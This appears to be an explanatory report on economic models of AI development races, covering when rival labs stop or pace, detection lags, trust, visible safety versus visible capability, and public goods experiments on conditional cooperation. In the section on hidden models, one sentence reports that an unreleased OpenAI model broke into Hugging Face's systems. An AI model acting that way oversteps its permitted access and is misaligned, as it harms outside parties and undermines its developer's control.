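Two equally capable firms develop at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises as its own capability grows and falls as its rival's grows. A firm that has stopped still earns money from its existing technology, but less and less while its rival keeps developing.

While either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the chance of disaster per unit of time, depends only on the more advanced firm's capability and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. In effect, the disaster hits both firms when the more advanced one reaches some unknown level of capability.

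In the simplest version, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α (0.5 in the paper's main example), and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β (0.25). The firm discounts future profits at rate r (0.1), and the hazard is λ. If time is in years, a year of the firm's own development raises its profits by about 65% in this example, and a year of its rival's lowers them by about 22%.

### Why instant observation limits the race

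Once a firm's rival has stopped, developing for longer raises all the firm's future profits at rate α but puts them at risk at rate λ. The firm should therefore continue while α is above λ and stop once λ reaches α. Suppose α is 0.5, and λ starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4 a year. A firm developing alone would then stop after about four years.

Suppose both firms are still developing after four years, and each sees immediately if the other stops. If one stops, the other is in the position just described and stops too, so either firm can end the race for both. Each firm chooses to stop because more development is not worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival makes no further progress. Fudenberg and Koh prove that development does not continue past this point in any equilibrium.

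Even with this limit, the chance of a disaster within the first four years is 63% in this example. The two firms would do better to stop together when λ reaches α − β, or 0.25, because each firm's progress also reduces the other's profits. They would reach that point after 2.3 years, with a 31% chance of disaster. But if one firm stopped then, the other would see it and continue alone until year four. Instant observation therefore keeps the firms from racing past the point where a lone developer would stop, but it doesn't make them stop at the earlier point that is best for both.

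With other profit functions, the race can end at different points. In one of the paper's examples, each firm's share of a growing market depends on its lead. With one set of values, the more advanced firm always stops between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time. The lower limit is when a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The firms either stop together at 3.5 or stop at different times before then, because if both planned to stop at the same earlier time, each would gain by continuing a little longer than the other.

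### How long a detection lag the firms can tolerate

Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The detection rate, ω, is 1 divided by the average delay, so a rate of 0.5 per year means an average delay of two years. News of a stop is always true but does not include the date of the stop. If a firm has heard nothing, its rival may still be developing, or it may have stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

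For this part, the paper holds the hazard at λ = 1, which means a 63% chance of disaster in each year of development. Each firm would then stop immediately if it knew the other had. The firm's prospects, measured in years of current profit, are:

| What happens | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both firms race until a disaster | 1/(r + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never notices | 1/(r + λ + β) | 0.74 |
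| Both firms stop now | 1/r | 10 |

Stopping first is worth 0.74 plus a fraction of the 9.26 that the firm would gain if its rival stopped too. That fraction is ω/(ω + r + λ + β), which accounts for the delay and for the chance of a disaster before the rival learns of the pause. Stopping first and racing are equally good when ω equals rα/(λ − α + β), which here is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. Stopping first is therefore at least as good as racing if the average lag is 15 years or less.

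If the lag is longer than that, racing forever is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping while the other, unaware that it has stopped, keeps racing. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium. If the lag is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

Changing one value at a time shows how each parameter affects the threshold.

| Change | Threshold rate | Longest tolerable average lag | Reason |
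| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.067 | 15 years | |
| α from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.15 | 6.7 years | Only a firm that keeps developing gains from its own progress |
| r from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.13 | 7.5 years | An impatient firm puts less value on the safe profits that follow a joint stop |
| λ from 1 to 2 | 0.029 | 35 years | A race exposes the firm to the hazard until disaster strikes, but a stop does so only until the rival notices |
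| β from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.05 | 20 years | The rival's progress also hurts a racing firm for longer |

(The example breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that r is larger than α − β, but the formulas give finite values without it.)

With a hazard of 1, the firms can tolerate a surprisingly long lag of fifteen years. The news then has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster, but a joint stop is worth so much more than a race that this chance is enough. A lower hazard makes the firms somewhat less tolerant, but the longest tolerable lag in this example is still at least five years as long as λ is above α, which means that each firm would stop if it knew the other had.

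Real lags may well be shorter. OpenAI took two or three months to disclose its September 2026 halt in training, and a lag of that length would not by itself make endless racing an equilibrium in this example.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

Even with fast detection, both firms want the race to end but each would rather the other stopped first, which game theorists call a war of attrition. If the average lag is six months, stopping first is worth 6.3 years of current profit. If the rival has just stopped, a firm that carries on until it learns of the pause gets 8.1 years of current profit, because it gains extra capability in the meantime.

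Firms will not hold out for long, because holding out is expensive and stopping second brings little advantage. When detection is fast, each year of racing together costs each firm about 7.5 years of current profit. The advantage of stopping second shrinks with the detection lag, from 0.63 years of profit when the average lag is about five weeks to 0.07 when it is about four days.

Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to show that, if detection is fast enough, the race runs past its earlier limit for an average time that is at most roughly proportional to the lag. The guarantee is fairly loose. With the example's values, their general proof applies only if the average lag is less than about three weeks. With a lag of four days, it limits the average overshoot to about nine weeks, during which the chance of disaster could be as high as 16%. A separate proof for this example shows that the firms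 eventually stop if the average lag is below 15 years, but it doesn't show how long they take.

### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop after learning of its own stop. The paper then supposes that each firm may instead be of a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. (The August revision by Fudenberg and Koh calls it "perceived rationality," and both versions measure it in odds, so that a probability of 50% is odds of 1.)

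Suppose a pause takes two years on average to be noticed. Stopping first is then worth 3.24 to a firm if its rival is willing to stop and 0.74 if the rival is not, compared with 1.18 for racing. The firm should therefore stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the rival is willing to stop.

Two firms could also stop together on a date they both expect. Alternatively, a firm could keep developing past that date until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. If the rival stops on the date, the firm gets 10 by stopping then too and 5.45 by waiting for confirmation. If the rival never stops, the firm gets 0.74 by stopping on the date and 1.18 by waiting. Stopping on the date is therefore better if the firm's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to its rival stopping then, is at least 8.7%.

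Three zones follow from these two thresholds:

| Trust (average lag of two years) | What can happen in equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 8.7% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms are unlikely to race forever |

In the highest zone, the chance that two firms that are both willing to stop will race forever is at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. If trust is 50%, the actual odds are 1 and the threshold odds are 0.21, so the chance is at most about 4%. But at 50% trust, there is a 75% chance that at least one firm is unwilling to stop, and a single firm that never stops makes disaster certain.

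### When faster detection prevents a joint stop

Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also makes a joint stop harder, because a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped gives up less when the wait is shorter.

| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
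| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the odds are 0.09, or trust of about 8.3%. The firms can stop together in equilibrium if the detection rate is below about 0.43. Above that rate, they can't, because each would rather wait for proof. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only at a rate of about 1.79, so between the two rates every equilibrium is a race to disaster.

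A joint stop is possible if the average lag is more than 2.3 years, and stopping first is worthwhile if it is less than about seven months. An inspection scheme that cut the lag from three years to one would therefore remove the only equilibrium in which the firms stop. Cutting it to six months would give a willing firm a reason to stop first.

The paper calls waiting for proof free-riding. In this report's terms it is closer to reciprocity, because the firm does stop once it sees that its rival has. Two reciprocators can therefore race to disaster while each waits for evidence that the other has stopped, as can two developers that each promise to pause once the other does.

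With the paper's values, faster detection can end joint stopping before it makes stopping first worthwhile only if trust is between 6.9% and 11.7%. At higher levels of trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile before joint stopping breaks down. At 8.3% trust, the chance that both firms are willing to stop is only 0.7%, so disaster is almost certain at any detection rate. AI companies may trust each other more than this, since the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined.

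A lower hazard makes the problem more relevant. Firms that think disaster is less imminent have less to gain from a joint stop, so they need more trust in each other to stop. With λ at 0.6 and the other values unchanged, the harmful range runs from about 34% to 42% trust. At 37.5% trust, both firms are willing to stop 14% of the time, and preventing the joint stop raises the chance of disaster from 86% to 100%.

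Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, argues that the paper supports sharing information about AI development and building tools to verify it, and compares this with nuclear arms control. Both would help, but mostly by showing whether a rival has stopped. In the model, trust concerns whether the rival would ever stop. Monitoring cannot fully replace that trust, because even with instant detection, stopping first requires trust of at least 4.7% with the paper's values, and 13% if the hazard is 0.6. The revised paper concludes that faster detection alone may not solve the problem.

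### How much depends on the assumptions

Both firms in the model know the hazard and agree on it. Suppose instead that one firm thinks the hazard is 1, while its rival thinks it is 0.4 and will stay there. Since 0.4 is below α, the rival would keep developing even after seeing the first firm stop. The rival is rational but behaves just like the type that never stops. The first firm therefore has to trust the rival's beliefs about risk as well as its rationality. Developers that disagree about the danger might gain more from sharing evidence about it than from faster monitoring.

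The model's risk comes from development and disappears when both firms stop. In an appendix to the August version, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that persists at the level already reached. A firm's restraint then depends on how much further development would add to the hazard, relative to the hazard it already faces. Suppose another year of development would add 0.2 to the hazard. If the hazard is already 0.2, the proportional loss from continuing is 0.2/(0.1 + 0.2), or 67% a year, which is more than the 50% gain, so the firm stops. If the hazard is already 1, the loss is only 18%, so the firm continues. Firms in greater danger have less left to lose, so they may race for longer.

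**A hazard set by one firm.** In the main model, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so one firm's stop does not make development less dangerous for the other. The same appendix covers a hazard that depends on how many firms are still developing. Suppose each firm contributes half of the hazard in the earlier example where it grows. Once one firm stopped, the other would face half the hazard and continue until year 5.8 rather than year 4. It would be free-riding on the reduction in risk, which the main model rules out by assumption. The paper therefore cannot show that rivals would respond to a visible stop by stopping too rather than by developing for longer.

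**Permanent stops.** Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot restart, because it might find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. This poorly describes OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026. Permanence makes a stop more convincing because the firm cannot reverse it, but also riskier because the firm cannot resume if its rival keeps going. The proof that the race has a limit depends on permanence. If firms could restart, the threat of renewed racing might sustain races beyond the limit or support earlier stops. Their later model allows reversible pauses, but it also lets firms hide their capability for a time, which the next section covers.

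The assumption that **news is never false** seems less important, at least in the paper's example. A firm has little reason to fake a stop, since it would actually want to stop once its rival had. Honest errors would also have to be very common before they mattered. Suppose that when a report is false, the rival will never stop, and that no better information will arrive. A firm that believes a false report gets 0.74 rather than 1.18, while a firm that ignores a true one gets about 1.7 rather than 10. The firm should therefore act on a report even if it is only 5% likely to be true. With a lower hazard, the firm would need more reliable reports.

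The limit under instant observation also holds for more than two firms, because each firm that stops leaves a smaller race among firms that can see it has stopped. The results on lags and trust cover only two equal firms. Trust is probably harder to establish among more firms, since one unwilling firm is enough to cause the disaster. If each of five firms is independently 90% likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is only 59%.

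A capability gap between developers could make stopping easier for the leader. If the leader stops when it is two years ahead, the laggard can develop for two years before it reaches capabilities that nobody has tried, and the hazard is zero during that time. If a stop takes two years to detect on average, the laggard has a 63% chance of learning about it within those two years. A stop by the laggard does not reduce the risk as long as the leader continues.

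Because a firm in the model can reduce risk only by stopping, the results apply best to a visible halt in training. They hardly apply to a developer that raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.6 while continuing to compete.

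## Showing safety compared with showing capability

A developer that sees a rival halt training learns something about both the rival's caution and how far its technology has advanced. Most race models vary only what developers know about each other's technological progress. Their results differ on whether this knowledge makes a race safer, and the reasons for the difference help predict what would happen if developers could see each other's safety levels.

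### Three states of knowledge about capability

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, with races in which each knows only its own and races in which everyone knows everyone's. (They think the first case is close to real AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.) In all three cases, the teams choose their safety levels once and never see each other's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

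| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everything is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the second row, teams that know nothing all choose the same safety level, so their scores vary over the same range as their capabilities, which is 2. If both teams are fully safe and one cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. But it already had an even chance of winning, and its AI is now 0.01 less likely to work, which subtracts 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so full safety is only just an equilibrium. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 1.8, the teams would choose a safety level of 0.9 and the risk would be 10%.

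A team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half its capability. Stronger teams therefore use half of their advantage for safety, so scores span a range of 1 rather than 2, and a team that makes a small cut in safety overtakes twice as many possible rivals. For a team with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.5, a cut of 0.01 raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. The gain and the loss are again both 0.005, but at a much lower level of safety.

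When everything is public, the leader's safety level depends on the capability gap. A quarter of races have a gap of at least 1 and are completely safe. In the rest, the average risk is 56%.

Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in this row because the two teams are close in capability more often than they are both weak. With private knowledge, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. Any close race is dangerous with public knowledge, however capable the teams are. The winner's safety level is below 0.5 in 25% of races with private knowledge and 44% of races with public knowledge. As the range of capability widens, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than pairs of close teams, so the difference grows in the third row.

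The last row reverses the order. When capability ranges only from 0 to 1, each team is weak enough to take risks unless it can see that it has a comfortable lead, and lower enmity makes a comfortable lead easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keeping it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

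### When a small lead does not settle the race

In the baseline model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, using a parameter called decisiveness, m, to set how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55% of the time if m is 2, 65% if m is 6, and always if m is infinite, which is the baseline case.

Two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(me) in this model, or full safety if that is more than 1. With enmity of 1, they are fully safe as long as decisiveness is no higher than 2. Solving the model for a few known gaps, again with enmity of 1, gives these chances of disaster:

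| Capability gap | Decisiveness of 2 | Decisiveness of 6 | Any lead is decisive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 0% |

Luck makes close races much safer, because cutting corners on safety gives a developer less of an advantage. It makes uneven races somewhat more dangerous, because the developer that is behind, which has a lower safety level, sometimes wins.

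When capabilities are public, states know how large the gap between them is. If it is wide, they compete less, and if it is narrow, they may cut safety drastically. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when the decisiveness parameter m is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. As decisiveness falls, states that know they are close quickly become more careful, whereas states that know only their own capability adjust slowly because they don't know whether the race is close. At every level of decisiveness, knowing no one's capability is at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

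The switch at 6 comes from simulations with particular values, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Decisiveness may also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939 and 1940, when physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the Americans were hurrying to build a bomb. Publicity could therefore help early in a race and do harm later.

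Their other historical cases are less convincing. Sputnik fits the prediction about narrow gaps. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, gave its own satellite program higher priority after the launch in October 1957, and put a satellite into orbit four months later. The "missile gap" is meant to illustrate the harm of secrecy, because the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had learned that the Soviets had 4 missiles to its own 40. Yet it went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965, so learning of its lead did not slow the race. Building more missiles also doesn't mean taking fewer precautions with each.

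A wide gap does not always calm a race in theory either, since Stafford and colleagues found that highly adversarial laggards may gamble. In a post about their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to change their views too much because of any one model, including their own.

### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that hiding capability makes a safe outcome harder to sustain. Their firms build capability over time instead of being assigned it at random. Each firm can change its speed, which ranges from 0 to 1, whenever it likes, so any pause is reversible.

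A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. Otherwise, there is no danger. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

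In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. Suppose also that the hazard is constant above the threshold. Firms that race together gain 0.5 more capability per unit of time than firms that pace together, so their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.5, firms profit more from racing together than from pacing together, and no agreement to pace can hold.

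If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm gets the full benefit of its own extra progress, which is 0.5 × 2, or 1. Racing therefore remains a best response to racing until the hazard reaches 1. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, only pacing is. (For hazards that rise with distance above the threshold, the paper uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.)

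Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 0.8 rather than 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. If the hazard rises with distance, more patient firms are also easier to keep pacing, because they care more about the greater danger later in a race.

In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has gone faster. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.34, so neither wants to start a race. But the threat works only if each firm can see its rival speed up.

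Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the firm for a fixed time. It becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only when the firm deploys it. A cheating firm can race during this lag while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival notices and starts racing, the cheater has a lead that the rival cannot close.

With the values above, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. One unit of time is how long a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

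| Hazard | Equilibria if capability is visible at once | Longest lag at which firms can pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any |

At a hazard of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, a cheater is 0.3 ahead when its rival notices. It then earns about 36% more than it would if the two were level, until a disaster ends the profits. A longer lag would make the lead large enough for cheating to be worthwhile.

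A shorter lag never makes pacing harder in this model, but it does not guarantee pacing, because racing together is also an equilibrium outcome at every lag. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, faster news of a permanent stop could prevent a joint stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an embedded evaluator such as METR.

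The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is doubtful, because an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. If hidden models are dangerous from the start, a developer that cheats by sprinting in secret risks disaster before it earns anything, which probably makes cheating less attractive than the race model implies.

### Why more information helps in one model and harms in the other

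Teams in the Armstrong model choose only once, so a team that learns its rival's capability can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut its own safety. When firms choose repeatedly, they can also use it to speed up in response to a rival that speeds up, and expecting this response can keep both firms slow.

The models also define capability differently. In the Armstrong model, it is a random endowment, so seeing it reveals nothing about a team's behavior. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it is the sum of a firm's past actions, so a firm that started level with the threshold and is now above it must have broken the pacing agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for making capability visible therefore rests partly on the fact that it shows whether firms have held back.

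Both effects could occur in one race. A published test result might show that two developers are almost level, which tempts both to cut corners, and that neither has exceeded an agreed limit, which reassures both. The reassurance matters only if a developer could still respond effectively to a breach. For example, agreements to pace fail when the hazard is 0.9 and the lag is above 0.61, and news that the race is close would then mostly encourage haste.

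### Publishing findings and auditing safety

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes closest to comparing openness about safety with openness about capability in one model. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. In the main example, which assumes a very dangerous technology, they choose 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, the share would be almost zero and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

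If every lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to that same pace without a rule requiring it. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them, so each would take account of the whole risk its research added. Delayed publication or private research would bring back part of the incentive to race.

Safety measures reduce the risk of catastrophe much less. If every lab in the model must spend 25% of its computing power on safety rather than 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. The labs respond by raising their research share to 75%, which is all the computing power they have left. The paper applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed or require companies to publish the audit results.

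This is weaker evidence than it may seem for showing capability rather than safety. Publishing findings gives rivals the capability itself, while publishing a test score only shows them how far behind they are. The model also imposes the higher safety spending on all the labs, so it cannot predict how a lab would respond to seeing a rival choose to spend more. It does suggest that making safety visible will not slow a race if each lab still gains as much from speed.

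### Private warnings of danger

Both firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know where the safety threshold is. Real developers may have to find out, and one may learn before the other that a system is more dangerous than expected. Telling the rival could lead both to slow down, but the rival may suspect the warning is a trick to make it fall behind.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to disclose its evidence to the other. The paper finds that labs can get caught in a "hysteresis trap", in which they require too high a level of risk before they act because they fear losing their position in the race. The labs then fail to coordinate even when the warnings are compelling.

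The second result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a rival initially thinks the danger is 10% likely to be real, a lab with real evidence always warns, and a lab without it gives an exaggerated warning 20% of the time. After a warning, the rival should think the danger is only 36% likely. If labs without real evidence exaggerated 5% of the time, the probability would be 69%.

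In the model, warnings are most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself, presumably because a lab is less tempted to exaggerate if its rival will soon find out. A rival that is nearly as advanced can probably check a warning soonest, but in the baseline model a leader also cuts safety most when its rival is close behind.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow the race. Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would change little in a winner-takes-all race unless it led to something like liability for the developers. It could even speed up the race if a developer thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. In the earlier example, a player puts its own chance of success at 60% and its rival's at 50%. If a warning raises the loss in a disaster from 100 to 1,000, the player's extra incentive to deploy first rises from 10 to 100.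 This again assumes that the rival will deploy if the player does not. A warning that persuaded both to wait would slow the race.

### What a rival learns from each

A developer that observes a rival's capability mainly learns how close the race is, which a laggard needs to know when deciding whether to overtake. Observing a rival's safety level shows what the rival is giving up to be careful and whether it is keeping its promises. A developer needs this information to decide whether to go on honoring an agreement, unless the agreement limits capability itself.

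In practice, showing safety is hard to separate from showing capability, because visible caution can reveal a lead. In the private version of the Armstrong model, with enmity of 1, a team's safety level is half its capability, so a rival that saw a safety level of 0.7 could infer a capability of 1.4. In the public version, a leader with a safety level of 0.5 must be 0.5 ahead in capability. If safety levels were visible, teams would know that they revealed this information and might choose different levels, but Armstrong and colleagues do not analyze that game.

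Anthropic's promise to delay when it clearly leads could have a similar effect. Competitors would learn from such a delay that Anthropic thinks it is comfortably ahead, which might lead some to give up trying to overtake it and others to speed up.

Observers also learn little from a developer's safety level unless they know its capability. A laggard with enmity of 0.5 that sees a leader with a safety level of 0.6 does better by overtaking if the capability gap is below 0.3, and by staying behind if the gap is wider. Observers also need to know capability to judge danger, because a testing program that is adequate for one model may be inadequate for a more capable successor. A developer can therefore keep its precautions constant while its technology becomes less safe.

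### Four combinations of visible and hidden

The table compares the possible effects of each combination, using the baseline model's payoffs with enmity of 0.5 and capability between 0 and 1. Safety is "visible" when one developer fixes its safety level and the other sees that level before choosing its own.

| | Safety hidden | Safety visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Capability hidden** | Formal result: 56% risk if each knows its own capability, 0% if neither does | Inference only |
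| **Capability visible** | Formal result: 42% risk | Calculated from the baseline payoffs: 16% risk if the leader commits first, 0% if the laggard does |

Risk is lower when both safety and capability are visible because a developer can commit to a safety level. This works only if the commitment is binding and the rival can see it accurately. If the leader moves first, enmity must also not be too high.

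*Cooperating against Catastrophe* belongs in the same category because capability in its model also reveals past restraint. It shows formally that, when choices are repeated, visible restraint can sustain pacing if the hazard is high enough and the lag short enough. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had information about both safety and capability, and responded to both.

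No formal result in this literature covers the remaining combination, visible safety with hidden capability, although disclosure laws and published safety audits push AI companies toward it. Rivals could check one another's precautions without learning that they were nearly level in capability, the knowledge that makes public races so dangerous in the baseline model. But because capability was hidden, they would struggle to tell whether those precautions were sufficient, and a developer could follow every agreed procedure while secretly racing ahead. Visible safety alone is therefore likely to work better for agreements about specific practices, such as testing before release, than for agreements about the pace of development.

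As a middle option, an evaluator with access to both companies could report only whether each company's most capable internal model was above an agreed threshold. For two firms coordinating their pace, this would expose a breach without revealing how far below the threshold either firm is. The companies would still need to agree on the threshold, which OpenAI's December proposal for shared safety checks does not set.

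## Laboratory evidence on conditional cooperation

Most of the models so far assume that developers care only about their own payoffs. But many people in experiments are conditional cooperators, who contribute more to a common good when others contribute more, even though contributing nothing would earn them more money. If the people who run AI companies do the same, a developer's visible caution could make a rival careful in cases where the models predict free-riding or exploitation.

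### The public goods game

Economists usually measure conditional cooperation with a public goods game. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) uses a version in which four players each have 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. The project pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but costs the contributor 0.6, whatever the others do.

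If everybody contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with four players and many possible levels of cooperation.

Fischbacher and colleagues asked each player for two decisions, because a single contribution does not show how a player would respond to others. Players first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. They then filled in a table of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die picked one player in each group whose table would count, and the other three players' first decisions determined which entry applied. Because any entry could cost them real money, players had a reason to answer honestly.

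Participants played the game once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A player who cared only about money would have entered 21 zeros.

Of the 44 students, 13 entered only zeros, and 22 were conditional cooperators. Six had a "hump-shaped" pattern, roughly matching the others up to about 10 tokens and giving less and less above that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Four of the conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most of the rest gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only about 12% of the conditional cooperators' entries were above it.

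Experimenters call someone a "free-rider" if they contribute nothing whatever the others do. In the race models, free-riding means that a developer lowers its own safety level because a rival's caution has already reduced the shared risk. The hump-shaped pattern looks more like this second kind of free-riding, although in this game a token earns the same return however much the others give.

### How common conditional cooperators are

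Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined more than 7,000 individual observations from 17 replications. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free-riding was also frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount regardless of what others did. Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, but a different mix of other types.

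The shares vary a good deal between studies. The table includes *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), a larger Swiss experiment; *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*; and *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), a Hungarian survey.

| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders |
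| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* | 282 | 44% | 25% |
| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* | 265 | 80% | 7% |

The Hungarian figure probably overstates conditional cooperation when people's own money is at stake, because the survey paid nobody. The figure also depends on how conditional cooperators are defined. The usual method counts anyone whose contributions rise reliably with those of others, even if that person always gives much less. The survey's stricter classification requires a cooperator to give at least as much as the others. About 61% of respondents met that standard, and 24% counted as free-riders of some kind.

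### Why contributions decay

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (*American Economic Review*, 2010) had 140 students fill in the contribution table and also play ten rounds in groups that changed at random. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round.

Imperfect matching can explain this decline. On average, students' tables followed the formula 0.956 + 0.425 × the others' average contribution. If the others give 8 tokens, the average student wants to give about 4.4. If everybody then expects 4.4, they give 2.8, and if they expect 2.8 in the next round, they give 2.1. Actual contributions fell more slowly, because the students lowered their expectations gradually and gave more than their tables predicted, especially in the early rounds.

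Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to separate the possible causes of the decline in contributions. When simulated players matched their expectations exactly, and formed those expectations as the students did, contributions stayed near 8 tokens. When the players used the students' actual tables, contributions declined much as they had in the laboratory. Giving every player the same average table produced nearly the same decline until the last few rounds. Contributions would therefore decay even without free-riders, although free-riders speed up the decay.

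Reciprocal developers could have the same problem. If two developers each aim for 90% of the safety level they last saw the other choose, their levels will fall from 0.8 to about 0.28 in ten rounds, even though neither is trying to overtake the other. They can avoid this decline by promising to match or exceed each other's precautions, as long as each can observe the other's level correctly.

Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, concludes that voluntary cooperation is fragile unless people can communicate, punish free-riders or choose whom they play with. AI companies can communicate and, to some extent, punish free-riders, so results from anonymous games without these options may understate how much the companies would cooperate.

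### Cooperation or confusion

Contributions would also fall if people misunderstood the game at first and gradually learned that giving costs them money. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) reports a test of this in which people played with computers, which do not benefit from generosity. The same behavioral types appeared as in games between people.

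In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) varied what players could see. Contributions fell most when players saw their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others gave. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reached a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

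This objection matters for AI developers because a company has more time and expertise than a student to work out which choice benefits it most. If people match others mostly out of confusion, companies will probably match each other much less.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly, and by their own test at most 4% misunderstood the game. Participants then gave more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of types also differed between the two.

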